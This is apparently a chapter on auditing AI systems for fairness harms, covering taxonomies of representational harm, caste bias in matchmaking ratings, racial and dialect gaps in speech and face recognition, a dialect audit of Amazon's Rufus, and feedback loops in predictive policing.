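*Demeaning* a group means presenting it as less worthy of respect. In the best-known case, Google Photos tagged an image of Black people as "gorillas". Neither the word nor the image would have been objectionable alone, but racists have long used that comparison to deny that Black people are fully human. Text classifiers can demean people less conspicuously. Shelby and colleagues cite research in which software for detecting toxic language was more likely to label text as toxic if it mentioned disability or LGBTQ identities.

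*Erasing* makes a group, or things connected to its identity, invisible. For example, when the blogging platform Tumblr banned "adult content", it also removed posts from queer communities.

To illustrate *alienating*, Katzman and colleagues imagine a photograph of suffragists marching for the vote, tagged "people", "walking" and "street". Every tag is correct, but they leave out the injustice the women were protesting. Katzman and colleagues treat alienating as a form of erasing, while Shelby and colleagues list it separately. The documented evidence comes from users' accounts, such as the image-search user's sense of not belonging.

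*Denying self-identification* means imposing a category on someone without their knowledge or consent, as the app that recognised only two genders did. Katzman and colleagues consider this a harm to the individual, though a pattern of such cases can also harm the group.

*Reifying* a social group means treating its boundaries as natural and fixed. For example, software that infers gender from a face template assumes that gender can be read from a face. Nobody can determine everyone's gender from a photograph, so a perfect score should worry an auditor, because the test labels probably rest on the same assumption.

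Fixing one of these harms can cause another. Removing all gender tags avoids reifying gender but can erase people for whom it matters. Giving Black and white football players the same mix of tags may reduce stereotyping while hiding experiences that differ by race. Katzman and colleagues suggest that the choice should depend on how the system is used. A social media company might remove a risky tag, while the developer of a tool that describes pictures to blind people might decide that leaving a group out is worse than occasionally getting a tag wrong.

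Readers also cannot infer from the test which harm a researcher had in mind. A count of offensive tags, a comparison of error rates and an experiment that changes one detail of a photograph can each provide evidence of any of the group harms. In *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, Laird, Barocas and colleagues therefore proposed several techniques for measuring each of five harms.

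### Words, acts and effects

Researchers often use "harm" for both what a system does and what happens as a result. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, separate the two with a theory that the philosopher J. L. Austin developed for human conversation. When someone asks "Can you pass the salt?", the *locutionary act* is uttering those words in that order. The *illocutionary act* is what the speaker does by uttering them, in this case making a request. The immediate *illocutionary effect* is that the hearer now faces a request. The *perlocutionary effects* are whatever happens in the world as a result. For example, the hearer may pass the salt, or may pass the pepper instead.

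Many versions of this theory explain meaning by the speaker's intention, but Corvi and colleagues deny that language models have intentions, so they rely instead on *uptake*, or how a human reader understands the output. A model can therefore demean someone without intending to, just as the head teacher can in Hellman's account.

On this view, a representational harm occurs when an output's effects include *entrenching* a harmful social hierarchy, an arrangement that gives some groups more power, status or resources than others. An advert that links Black names with arrest does this. In allocative and quality-of-service harms, the system *enacts* such a hierarchy by helping to distribute those advantages, as when a mortgage system wrongly turns Black applicants away.

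Corvi and colleagues place the harm in an act's effects because identifying the act does not establish all its effects. Su Lin Blodgett's earlier taxonomy, for example, listed reduced participation in public debate as a representational harm. Researchers cannot tell whether people have stopped taking part in public debate by counting a chatbot's insults. They would have to observe people over time and under different conditions.

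The three acts that Corvi and colleagues define differ in how they compare people:

- *Stereotyping* presents the members of a group as similar to each other and different from outsiders, and treats the shared trait as a sign of genuine membership. "Gay men are not very masculine" implies that a masculine gay man is less authentically gay. The trait may also be neutral or flattering.
- *Demeaning* takes power or status from a group by stressing how it differs from others, without making the trait a test of membership. The example is "Obviously bisexuals are messed up".
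- *Erasure* takes power or status from a group by ignoring differences that matter, as in "There is no way that bisexuality is a real thing".

Corvi and colleagues divide these acts into 36 finer patterns, of which 4 are stereotyping, 20 demeaning and 12 erasing. The patterns cover commands and threats as well as descriptions, so "Avoid them at all costs!" counts even though it attributes no trait to anyone. To entrench a hierarchy, an output must bring it to mind and also assert that it is right, give a reason for it, encourage people to act on it, or try to change who belongs in it. A question about where the local gay community likes to meet brings a hierarchy to mind but does none of these other things.

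These more precise definitions are still not politically neutral. One erasing pattern is advocating the same treatment for everyone, as in "They shouldn't get special treatment just because they're disabled". Many people would agree that this can deny someone a ramp or extra time in an exam. Others believe that fairness means one rule for all, and an auditor who adopts this taxonomy sides against them.

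### A compliment under analysis

The method is most useful for sentences that contain no obvious insult. Corvi and colleagues give an example with a blank for the name of a group, which might be filled in to read "Disabled people are so brave in the face of so much adversity."

| Part of the speech act | "Can you pass the salt?" | The sentence about disabled people |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Five words in order | Twelve words in order |
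| Act | A request | A description that reduces a group to a flattering trait |
| Immediate effect | The hearer faces a request | The group appears simpler than it is |
| Effects in the world | Someone may pass the salt | The sentence may entrench a hierarchy and change readers' beliefs or feelings |

An analyst would first note that the sentence describes the world, and that the relevant hierarchy places non-disabled people above disabled people. The sentence presents disabled people as all alike and as different from everyone else. Corvi and colleagues call this pattern "glorifying" and classify it as demeaning. If a reader also takes bravery to be what makes someone a proper disabled person, the method allows the analyst to label the sentence stereotyping as well.

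The analyst must then explain how the compliment entrenches the hierarchy. Most plausibly, it helps to justify the hierarchy by treating hardship as a test of character and not as something other people could reduce, for example by building a lift. That reading depends on the context, since the same words would serve a different purpose if a user had asked for examples of clichés to avoid. The *ABLEIST* study of hiring scenarios found the pattern in practice, with language models portraying disabled candidates as superhuman.

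Corvi and colleagues hold that entrenchment happens when the system generates the output, so an auditor who identifies the act infers the harm from the theory. That inference does not establish whether thousands of such compliments lower disabled people's standing. The experiment with faulty subtitles came closer to testing for an effect of that kind, because it recorded how viewers rated the speakers.

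### Harm to beliefs and feelings

Chien and Danks look for representational harm in its effects on what people believe and feel. They surveyed definitions of the term and found that almost all relied on observable behaviour, such as derogatory language or discrimination. They object that these definitions leave out these effects and do not establish whether an output changes society or merely reflects it. An unflattering association may also be accurate and useful. If a model links less education with lower creditworthiness, a government could use that finding to direct help. Removing the link might lead lenders to approve loans without the support borrowers need.

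They therefore propose to include harmful changes in attention, beliefs, intentions and emotions. In their main example, a user asks ChatGPT for famous footballers and receives a list of men, including Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo. When the user asks where the names came from, ChatGPT cites "general knowledge" and a diverse range of sources, but does not mention that women are missing. A girl who plays football might conclude that she has no future in the sport, even though the answer contains no insult and does not deny her any resource.

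Existing psychological questionnaires could help detect such a change, including a 4-item scale of perceived competence and a 23-item scale of feelings of inadequacy. A researcher would need to give them before and after the conversation, without knowing beforehand that it would turn to football. The effects might take years to appear, frequent surveys would annoy users, and some users would not want to reveal their gender. Effects can also be too small to notice in one person but important across a population, for instance if a million girls each became slightly less likely to join a team.

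Because of these difficulties, Chien and Danks expect researchers will often have to infer changes in people's minds from their behaviour. The behaviour is evidence of the harm but does not define it. Their football conversation is only an illustration, since nobody measured whether it discouraged anyone.

Corvi and colleagues, who classify acts, regard their approach as complementary to Chien and Danks's, which classifies effects. The two approaches can still lead to different verdicts. If every reader dismisses a demeaning sentence and feels no worse, Chien and Danks have no effect to classify, but Corvi and colleagues could still say that the output entrenched a hierarchy. The list of male footballers might pass a check for demeaning sentences and still discourage a reader. An auditor who has the resources should label a sample of outputs and also study some of the people who read them.

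### A labelled set of stereotypes

FairPrism, a dataset that Fleisig and colleagues published in 2023, shows how difficult it can be to label dignity violations. It contains 5,000 examples of English prompts and AI-generated responses. Human annotators marked whether, and to what extent, each example stereotyped or demeaned people by gender or sexuality. Annotators were instructed to rate a statement about a whole group as "very" stereotyping or demeaning and a statement about an individual as only "somewhat" so.

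Corvi and colleagues agree with FairPrism that "Women are terrible at math" is stereotyping. Fleisig and colleagues, who wrote FairPrism, consider "Sally is terrible at math" a milder case, but Corvi and colleagues classify it as a possible harm to an individual, because Sally may be bad at math, or may not be a woman or even a person. Annotators also disagreed about "Keep your daughters locked up!", perhaps because FairPrism's definitions do not clearly cover commands. Corvi and colleagues' newer taxonomy includes a pattern for sentences like this, which advocate treating people like children, animals or objects.

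Corvi and colleagues expect their scheme to reduce such disagreements, but they did not test it with annotators. They also acknowledge that it concerns individual outputs and would need adapting to compare them. For example, a model might write that Sally, Maria and Aisha are terrible at maths but never write this about Tom. The scheme would not flag any single sentence, because the stereotype shows only when many outputs are compared.

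### Caste in matchmaking

*Sima Alunty* (Naik, Kar and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit that made such a comparison for caste, a hereditary system of rank in South Asia that families maintain largely by marrying within their own caste. The researchers started with 200 anonymised profiles from the Indian matrimonial site Shaadi.com, half of men and half of women. They gave each profile every combination of five castes and five incomes and left everything else unchanged, which produced 5,000 versions.

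The castes, from the top of the traditional hierarchy down, were Brahmin, Kshatriya, Vaishya, Shudra and Dalit. Five language models rated the profiles from one to ten for social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability. Each model was prompted to judge from the point of view of a 25-year-old of a given caste and gender who was "open to love but comes from a traditional family".

The following figures are for GPT-5-nano when it rated women from a man's viewpoint. They show how many points a candidate's rating fell when one detail changed, controlling for other attributes.

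| Change in the candidate | Social acceptance | Cultural compatibility | Marital stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brahmin man: Dalit instead of Brahmin | 3.31 | 2.42 | 1.63 |
| Dalit man: Brahmin instead of Dalit | 3.81 | 2.72 | 2.38 |
| Vaishya man: Dalit instead of Brahmin | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Any man: lowest income instead of highest | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

Caste affected candidates' ratings far more than income did. Moving between the lowest income band (200,000 to 400,000 rupees a year) and the highest (5 to 7.5 million) changed a candidate's social acceptance score by only about a quarter of a point. Income mattered more for marital stability, where the penalty for each step of caste distance was about half as large as for social acceptance.

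The large penalties in the first two rows reflect a preference for the man's own caste. The Dalit man's rating of a Brahmin woman fell slightly further than the Brahmin man's rating of a Dalit woman. The Vaishya row is better evidence of ranking because Vaishya is in the middle of the hierarchy, equally distant from Brahmin and Dalit, yet the Dalit candidate still received a lower rating than the Brahmin candidate. When a Vaishya woman assessed men, the gap in social acceptance was larger, at 1.07 points.

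On Hellman's account, the ranking is the clearer insult because it places Dalits below others at the same distance. The preference for one's own caste is also objectionable, since Naik and colleagues describe marriage within caste as one of the ways the hierarchy survives.

Among the models, Gemini produced the largest differences in ratings, while Qwen's ratings were nearly uniform. BharatGPT, which its developers adapted to Indian languages and settings, also gave Dalit candidates lower ratings, so this adaptation was not enough to remove the pattern.

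The prompt has the models predict how a traditional family would react, so their ratings may accurately describe prejudice, since a 2012 survey found that only about 5 percent of Indian marriages crossed caste lines. Naik and colleagues therefore do not present the ratings as the models' unprompted preferences. How the ratings are used matters as much as it does for risk scores. A sociologist could use them to study how language models represent caste. If a matrimonial site sorted its search results by them, Dalit users would appear lower on the page because of their caste, which would demean them and also reduce their opportunities.

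Researchers have also begun to give communities more say in what counts as an insult. *Back to the Communities* (2025) presents a community-driven evaluation of the cultural sensitivity of text-to-image models. It recommends naming the specific harm under study, because the general label "algorithmic bias" can hide how serious the consequences are and who suffers them.

### Why practitioners build their own tests

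People who evaluate AI products for a living seldom find the published tests usable. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 of them for an hour each between June and August 2024. Most worked at large technology companies or AI start-ups. They knew of many public datasets, scores and tools, but at most two participants used any given one.

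Participants often did not trust a test to measure what it was supposed to. One examined a dataset for detecting gender bias in hate speech filters and found that many samples contained gender keywords but had nothing to do with bias. Others found mislabelled examples. Half of the participants were uncomfortable with public tests because a model might have seen the questions in training.

Every participant had also rejected tests that did not fit the product. A list of racial stereotypes from ordinary conversation may be of little use for checking a workplace assistant, so many teams wrote their own tests. Even a suitable test can leave a team unsure what to do with its result. One participant described getting a score and having to ask, "when will this number become problematic?" Another said that measuring harms with no clear remedy was unlikely to be useful, because a team has limited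 time each week.

Some obstacles came from employers. Security rules prevented staff from sending customers' data to outside tools, and licences prevented them from using certain datasets. One company wanted a short list of cases that must never fail, such as 30 examples to run before each release, but it was hard to reduce a benchmark with thousands of items to that. Several participants had less incentive to measure representational harms than other kinds, such as quality-of-service harms, so a company can know that its product might demean people and still not check.

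Harvey and colleagues do not claim that these problems are equally common everywhere. They sent cold emails to 73 practitioners and got one interview from them, and people who had struggled with public tests may have been more willing to talk. Their main recommendation is that test designers define the harm precisely before building anything, as Corvi and colleagues try to do. Several researchers, including Hanna Wallach, worked on both papers, so the agreement is not independent support. A better definition would also not address licences or lack of time.

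### Is "dignity" too vague to audit?

Some ethicists think the word "dignity" is itself vague. *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* (Rueda, Ausín and colleagues, *Patterns*, 2025) points out that the European Union's AI Act uses the word six times without defining it. "Dignity" can refer to *status dignity*, which depends on a person's rank, manners or merit, or to *intrinsic dignity*, which every human being has equally.

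The claim that AI threatens dignity means different things for intrinsic dignity and status dignity. If intrinsic dignity is inviolable, no machine can damage it. Rueda and colleagues suggest that critics usually mean that a system treats people as if they had no dignity. AI can damage status dignity, but critics who claim this should specify the damage.

Rueda and colleagues also object that people can use the word "dignity" to end an argument without giving a reason. Writers have appealed to dignity both for and against robots that care for elderly people. These appeals often stand in for a more concrete concern, such as equality, autonomy, avoiding undue harm or the loss of human contact. Rueda and colleagues would rather discuss those concerns directly, but they do not reject the word entirely.

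Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues (2025) replied in the same journal eight months later with *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics*. They agree that careless use of the term is unhelpful but argue that researchers can easily be more precise by stating which kind of dignity they mean, and whether they are concerned with a designer's effort to show respect or a user's experience of receiving it. The two can differ when a company copies a respectful feature from one country to another, where users find that it ignores their needs.

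Their central argument is that autonomy and equality help to form dignity but cannot replace it. They compare dignity to socioeconomic status, which depends on income, education and occupation. A wealthy person may have little education, so income alone is a poor measure of status. The factors that matter most can also vary between countries. Similarly, a system could give users plenty of choice and still treat some of them unequally.

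The analogy explains why no single value can substitute for dignity, but Rueda and colleagues can accept that and measure several values. Lamberton and colleagues need to show that something important remains after an auditor has measured them all. They cite a five-item survey of whether people feel respected, and argue that researchers should measure dignity separately from the factors that contribute to it, then study how the two are related. They also point to a "Dignity Lens" that a data science team has adopted in its daily work. Its adoption is evidence that the idea is practical, but Ruster helped develop the lens, and the team's use of it does not show that users are treated better.

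The two views would lead to different audits of a robot that feeds residents in a care home. An auditor who followed Rueda and colleagues would leave "dignity" off the checklist and check whether residents can refuse the robot, whether poorer residents get it more often than richer ones, and how much human company residents lose. An auditor who followed Lamberton and colleagues would check the same things and also ask residents whether they feel the home respects their worth. If the robot passed every other test but residents still felt humiliated, only the second auditor would find out.

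A survey of this kind works only when people know how a system treats them. A Dalit user of a matrimonial site who never sees the compatibility score may report feeling respected. An auditor has to find that insult by changing the caste on the profile and comparing the ratings, as Naik and colleagues did.

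## Performance disparities between groups

A Dalit user may never find out about a low compatibility score, but people usually notice when a product cannot understand them. They have a harder time telling whether it fails other people just as often. Finding out requires comparing groups, and the size of the measured gap depends partly on how the auditor compares them.

### Word errors by race

As a formula, the word error rate from the courtroom example is

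word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose a tenant says "I did not sign the lease on Monday" and the machine transcribes this as "I did sign the lease on a Sunday". It has replaced one word, dropped one and added one, for three errors in eight words, a rate of 0.375.

Leading speech recognisers of the late 2010s made more errors with Black Americans than with white Americans. For *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) ran recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers through products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They cut the interviews into short clips and compared 2,141 clips from each group, matched by the speaker's age and gender and the length of the clip. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser was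 the most accurate, with rates of 0.27 and 0.15, and Apple's was the least accurate, with 0.45 and 0.23.

The white speakers all lived in California and the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so region could explain some of the gap. Koenecke and colleagues think dialect explains more of it. A linguist counted features of African American English in 150 clips, and clips with more of these features tended to have more errors. Among the Black speakers, those in Rochester, New York, used the fewest of these features, and their median error rate was 0.20, close to the 0.18 for white speakers in Sacramento. Only 13 people from Rochester took part, but the result suggests that "Black speakers" only roughly describes the people the recognisers failed.

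A developer who looked only at an overall score could have missed all this. If white speakers supply 90 percent of the words in a test set, the overall rate is

0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.206

or about 0.21, which is close to the rate for white speakers and far from the rate for Black speakers. An update could even improve the overall score while widening the gap. If the rate fell to 0.17 for white speakers and rose to 0.40 for Black speakers, the overall rate would drop to 0.193.

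### Difference, ratio and the worst-served group

The obvious remedy is to report the error rate for each group. Auditors often also want a single number for the gap. The *difference* between 0.35 and 0.19 is 0.16, or 16 more errors per 100 words. The *ratio* is about 1.8. *Worst-group performance* is the rate for the worst-served group, here 0.35.

These measures can rank the same products differently. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. They gathered official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin type. The programs mislabelled these percentages of faces:

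| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

Microsoft's program had the smallest gap in error rates between its best-served and worst-served groups, at 20.8 percentage points, and IBM's had the largest, at 34.4. IBM's error rate was about 116 times as high for darker-skinned women as for lighter-skinned men. Microsoft's ratio is undefined because its program made no errors on lighter-skinned men, and a single such error would have made the ratio very large. Ranking by ratio could therefore place Microsoft last, even though its program made the fewest errors on darker-skinned women. Ratios can mislead unless they are reported with the error rates.

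As with the faked images of girls, looking at one trait at a time would understate the disparities for people with certain combinations of traits. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7 percent for all women and 12.9 percent for all darker-skinned people, but 20.8 percent for darker-skinned women. Auditors also cannot assume that the same combination always fares worst. In the speech study, Black men fared worst, with an error rate of 0.41, compared with 0.30 for Black women.

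Finer groups contain fewer people, so the error rates measured for them are less certain. The parliamentarians included about 271 darker-skinned women. If a program's true error rate for such women is 20 percent, a test on 271 of them will usually give a result between 15 and 25 percent. One of the older test sets that Buolamwini and Gebru examined had only about 22 darker-skinned women, and a test on so few could easily give anything from 3 to 37 percent. An auditor using that test set could not tell whether the program's error rate differed between groups.

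A group's average can also hide how often the system fails completely. Koenecke and colleagues treated a transcript as unusable if the clip's average error rate exceeded one half. By this measure, 23 percent of the clips of Black speakers and 1.6 percent of the clips of white speakers had unusable transcripts. This disparity was more than tenfold, although the ratio of the groups' average error rates was less than two.

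Both studies are now dated. Buolamwini and Gebru ran their tests in the spring of 2017, so their figures are not reliable evidence about the face software on sale today. More recent evidence on speech comes from American home healthcare. In *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) tested speech recognisers on conversations between patients and nurses. One Amazon recogniser in that study had a median word error rate of 50 percent for Black patients and 33 percent for white patients, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a 2026 review. The ratio, about 1.5, is lower than in 2020, but the recordings were different, so this is not evidence that the gap has narrowed. The error rates do show that a large gap persisted in a commercial product several years after Koenecke and colleagues had publicised the problem.

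### Where the gap comes from

Koenecke and colleagues traced the speech gap by eliminating other explanations. The recognisers' vocabularies covered 98 to 99 percent of the words that speakers of either race used, so missing words could not explain it. Grammar apparently could not explain it either, because the Black speakers' word sequences were, on average, easier to predict for publicly available language models, which predict the next word in a sentence. The researchers then compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words, such as "and then a lot of the". The error rates for Black speakers were still about twice as high. That left pronunciation, rhythm and pitch as explanations, and the researchers concluded that the companies had probably trained their systems on too little audio from Black speakers.

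More recordings of African American English would help, though perhaps not all speakers equally. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025) points out that the dialect varies by region and generation, so a fixed collection can go out of date or favour some speakers over others. In language models, filters meant to remove harmful text from the training data also disproportionately remove text by or about minorities.

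Another cause of performance disparities, according to Shelby and colleagues, is design choices that optimise a model for "particular imagined users". In the disability research that Wang and colleagues reviewed, fingerprint readers fail for people with tremors, and face recognition can fail for blind people who do not hold their heads at the expected angle to the camera. The designers probably excluded these people unintentionally, by assuming that users have steady fingers and can see the screen.

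Test sets can hide these disparities when they include few people from the groups with the highest error rates. IJB-A, a set of faces released by a U.S. government agency, was meant to be geographically diverse, yet 79.6 percent of the people in it had lighter skin and only 4.4 percent were darker-skinned women. If IBM's error rates for each group had been the same on IJB-A as on the parliamentary photographs, its overall error rate would have been about 5 percent instead of 12.1 percent.

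Default settings can also contribute to disparities. Camera makers often calibrate exposure for lighter skin, so images of darker faces may lack some information before any software analyses them. Buolamwini and Gebru also criticise the companies for fixing the cut-off between "male" and "female", which left customers unable to choose a different balance of errors. IBM did supply a confidence score with each label. The scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but as low as about 0.75 for darker-skinned women, so a customer who accepted only very confident answers would have rejected more of the labels for these women.

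The way errors are measured can also favor the majority. Koenecke and colleagues removed punctuation and capital letters from every transcript before counting errors, which is sensible for comparing companies that format text differently. But Wang and colleagues cite research in which punctuation errors in captions hindered deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers more than spelling mistakes did. Two captioning services could therefore have the same word error rate even if only one produced captions that these viewers could follow comfortably.

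### Auditing a chatbot for dialect

Dialect affects typed text as well. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, set out a method in five steps and tried it on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant:

1. Choose a chatbot and a way to send it messages.
2. Collect questions that its users would plausibly ask.
3. Rewrite each question in several dialects.
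4. Decide what good service means for this product, and collect the answers.
5. Compare the quality of the answers across dialects.

The auditor needs only the access a customer has. If the company offers no way to automate the questions, the auditor can type them by hand or copy the chatbot by giving its hidden instructions to a publicly available model. The definition of good service depends on the product. A shopping assistant that refuses a direct question has failed, but a tutor may be right to refuse if its developer told it not to reveal answers.

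Rewriting the questions is the hardest step. Some earlier audits used tweets in African American English paired with "translations" into standard English by online workers. Harvey and colleagues inspected one such collection and found that the instructions told workers to correct punctuation and spell out abbreviations. The workers also often removed swear words they should have kept, and in more than a tenth of cases the original tweet contained more swearing than its translation. A model that responded worse to the original might therefore have been reacting to rudeness or informality. Harvey and colleagues instead used Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules based on linguists' records of each dialect. They advise against using a language model for the rewriting because such models exaggerate dialects.

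For Rufus, they started with questions Amazon had published as suggestions or examples. They kept the standard versions and produced others in Appalachian, Chicano, African American, Indian and Singaporean English. They then made each version less formal in stages by removing capitals, then removing punctuation, then adding typing errors. This gave them 720 prompts, 30 for each combination of dialect and formality. They entered every prompt by hand in Amazon's mobile app and recorded whether the answer was unsure (for instance, if Rufus asked for more details) and whether it was wrong.

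Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the standard English versions. It also gave significantly more unsure answers to questions in Indian and Singaporean English. Typing errors made the disparities worse.

Many of the errors came from questions that left out "is", which African American and Singaporean English allow, as in "This jacket machine washable?" When questions about a particular product included the verb, Rufus answered 6 of 108 incorrectly, or 6 percent. When otherwise identical questions left it out, Rufus failed on 25 of 36, or 69 percent, and searched for other products instead of answering. A finding this specific is more useful to a developer than a general score for dialect bias because it shows what to fix.

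The researchers also built a copy of Rufus from instructions that someone had posted online. The copy matched the real assistant more than 90 percent of the time on whether an answer expressed uncertainty. However, they could not use it to check whether answers were correct, because it had no access to Amazon's product pages.

The audit found no significant disadvantage for Chicano English, but this is weak evidence of equal service. Multi-VALUE's source lists 32 features for that dialect at the relevant frequency, compared with 76 for Appalachian English, and many of the "Chicano" prompts were identical to the standard ones. Multi-VALUE also changes grammar more than vocabulary. Harvey and colleagues say that their results demonstrate bias against text in a dialect, which is not the same as bias against the people who speak it. Real users might write to a shopping assistant quite differently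 from these prompts, and some might already have learned to avoid their dialect when they address a machine.

### When a gap becomes a harm

A measured gap is only a hazard until somebody bears a cost, such as an extra hour a week spent correcting dictation at work.

The cause of the gap also matters. In Truong and colleagues' scheme, dialect clearly should make no difference. A poor microphone might justify a worse transcript, though this is less convincing if one group has poor microphones because its members can only afford cheap phones.

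Shelby and colleagues take their examples of all three quality-of-service harms (alienation, increased labour and lost benefit) from one study. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African American users of voice technology to keep a two-week diary of their experiences. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, have since surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented dialects in Atlanta, Miami Beach, Tucson and along the Gulf Coast.

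Both studies found signs of *alienation*. In the diary study, 23 of the 30 participants felt frustrated when errors occurred, and six said the errors made them think about their race. In the later survey, some people recognised that the technology was built for others but still blamed themselves when it failed. One participant in Atlanta reported feeling "inadequate speaking my own first language". Word error rate does not measure how errors make speakers feel.

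The *increased labour* consisted largely of speaking differently. Twenty-eight of the diary participants changed how they spoke. In the survey, 83 percent repeated themselves and 27 percent imitated the voice assistant's speech. One person described using a "white voice" with Siri to get a quick response.

Some people also *lost the benefit* of the technology. A diary participant who had to reread and correct a dictated message concluded that typing it would have been just as easy. Half of the survey participants said they stopped using the technology because of its failures. In Tucson, where most participants were Native American, 20 of 25 said so.

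Neither study can show how much more of this burden these groups carry than others do, because neither included a comparison group of people who speak standard English, who also sometimes have to repeat themselves to their phones. Mengesha and colleagues also deliberately recruited people who believed that errors happened because of the way they spoke, so the 93 percent who adapted their speech is not an estimate for African Americans in general. The strongest case combines the two kinds of research. Koenecke and colleagues showed that the errors were unequal, and the diaries and survey describe how errors affect the people who get more of them.

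The extra labour can also make the disparity harder to detect. A developer who calculates error rates from everyday use measures speech that many people have already adapted to the machine, and has no recordings from people who gave up using it. The rates could look equal because one group is doing more work. An auditor should therefore test the system on recordings of people speaking as they would to friends, and count repeated and abandoned requests.

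### Equality by making the service worse

A developer can close a gap without helping anyone. The first row of this table uses the averages from 2020, and the other two are invented:

| Recogniser | White speakers | Black speakers | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 1.8 |
| Deliberately degraded | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Improved for everyone | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 2.4 |

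The degraded recogniser achieves perfect parity by making service worse for white speakers without improving it for Black speakers. Philosophers call this *levelling down* and use it as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake. The improved recogniser serves both groups better but has the worst ratio of the three. An auditor who required parity would therefore reject it, even though most users of either race would choose it.

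Worst-group performance avoids this mistake, because it is 0.35 for the first two recognisers and 0.12 for the third. But it does not distinguish the measured recogniser from the degraded one, so a developer relying on it would not see that the recogniser had become worse for white speakers without benefiting anyone else. Reporting every group's rate before and after a change solves both problems.

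Levelling down can be worthwhile when people compete, because their prospects depend partly on how they compare with one another. If an employer reads automatic transcripts of job interviews and only one candidate's is full of errors, that candidate may lose standing, as speakers with faulty subtitles did. Making all the transcripts equally bad would remove this disadvantage, though it would be better to make them equally good or have a person transcribe the interviews. An employer who can do neither in time has a reason to stop using the software for everyone, including the candidates it serves well.

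### Accuracy and surveillance

It is fair to assume that people want better recognition from a voice assistant, but less so from a police camera. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2016 investigation of 100 American police departments, which found that African Americans were more likely than others to be stopped and to have police search for their faces in a database. At least 117 million Americans were in such databases.

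An invented example shows why equal accuracy would not make this fair. Suppose a city has equal numbers of Black and white residents, and the police run searches on 1,000 Black and 200 white residents a year. The software produces a false match in 5 percent of the searches on Black residents and 1 percent of those on white residents, so it wrongly matches 50 Black residents and 2 white ones. If the developer lowers the rate for Black residents to 1 percent as well, the software will wrongly match 10 Black residents and 2 white ones. That spares 40 people a year a false match, but Black residents are still five times as likely to suffer one because the police search for them five times as often. The software has also become better at tracking the people it identifies correctly.

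Disabled people can face a similar problem. Wang and colleagues describe systems that detect Parkinson's disease from mouse movements, or depression from a person's voice. An accurate result could lead to early treatment for someone who asked for the test, but if an employer ran it secretly, greater accuracy would make the intrusion worse.

The objection is strongest when people cannot refuse the system and someone else controls the result. It is much weaker for captions, dictation or unlocking a wheelchair user's laptop, where poor recognition mainly hurts the person it fails. But the same improvement can serve both kinds of use. A speech recogniser that accurately transcribes African American English could caption a lecture or help the authorities search thousands of recorded phone calls.

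The usual remedy for a performance disparity is to collect more data from the groups that a system serves badly. Three-quarters of the participants in Liang and Wassink's survey were willing to provide voice samples to improve speech recognition. In Atlanta, 62 percent were willing and another 31 percent answered "maybe". An auditor who recommends collecting such samples should also ask the developer what else it may use them for and whether speakers can later withdraw them.

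## Downstream effects on society

If speech recognisers became accurate for every dialect, the authorities could search everyone's recorded calls, and people might become more guarded on the phone. An auditor who checked individual transcripts would find nothing wrong, because the harm would come from the ability to search millions of accurate transcripts.

Taxonomies usually sort AI's downstream effects on society into five areas: information, culture, politics, the economy and the environment. Auditors can use these categories to decide where to look for damage, but not to learn how it builds up. Damage can accumulate through repetition, feedback, many institutions using similar models, and changes in how people behave.

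### Repetition

An effect can be too rare to detect in an experiment and still reach many people. Suppose a chatbot's answer about a medicine leaves one reader in 1,000 with a lasting false belief. A researcher who tests 500 readers has about a 60 percent chance of finding no cases. If 50 million people read the answer, about 50,000 of them will form the false belief. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) warns that small experiments can miss such harms, which may become visible only at scale.

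Weidinger and colleagues cite research in which repeated exposure made people more likely to believe misinformation, so a test of a single conversation may understate the effect of a year's use. Engineers can measure the energy that one answer uses, but the environmental damage depends on how many answers people request and where the data centre gets its power and cooling water.

### Feedback in police patrols

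In a feedback loop, a system's output changes the data that the system uses later. Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, with equal crime. Past patrols recorded 60 incidents in North and 40 in South. Each day the police send one patrol to the district with more recorded incidents, and the patrol finds and records one incident there.

| | Records in North | Records in South | North's share of records | North's share of crime |
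|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% | 50% |
| After 50 days | 110 | 40 | 73% | 50% |
| After 100 days | 160 | 40 | 80% | 50% |

A patrol in South would have found just as many incidents, but the police never sent one there. An auditor who compared the forecasts with the new records would see no errors, because every day the software predicted an incident in North and the police found one there.

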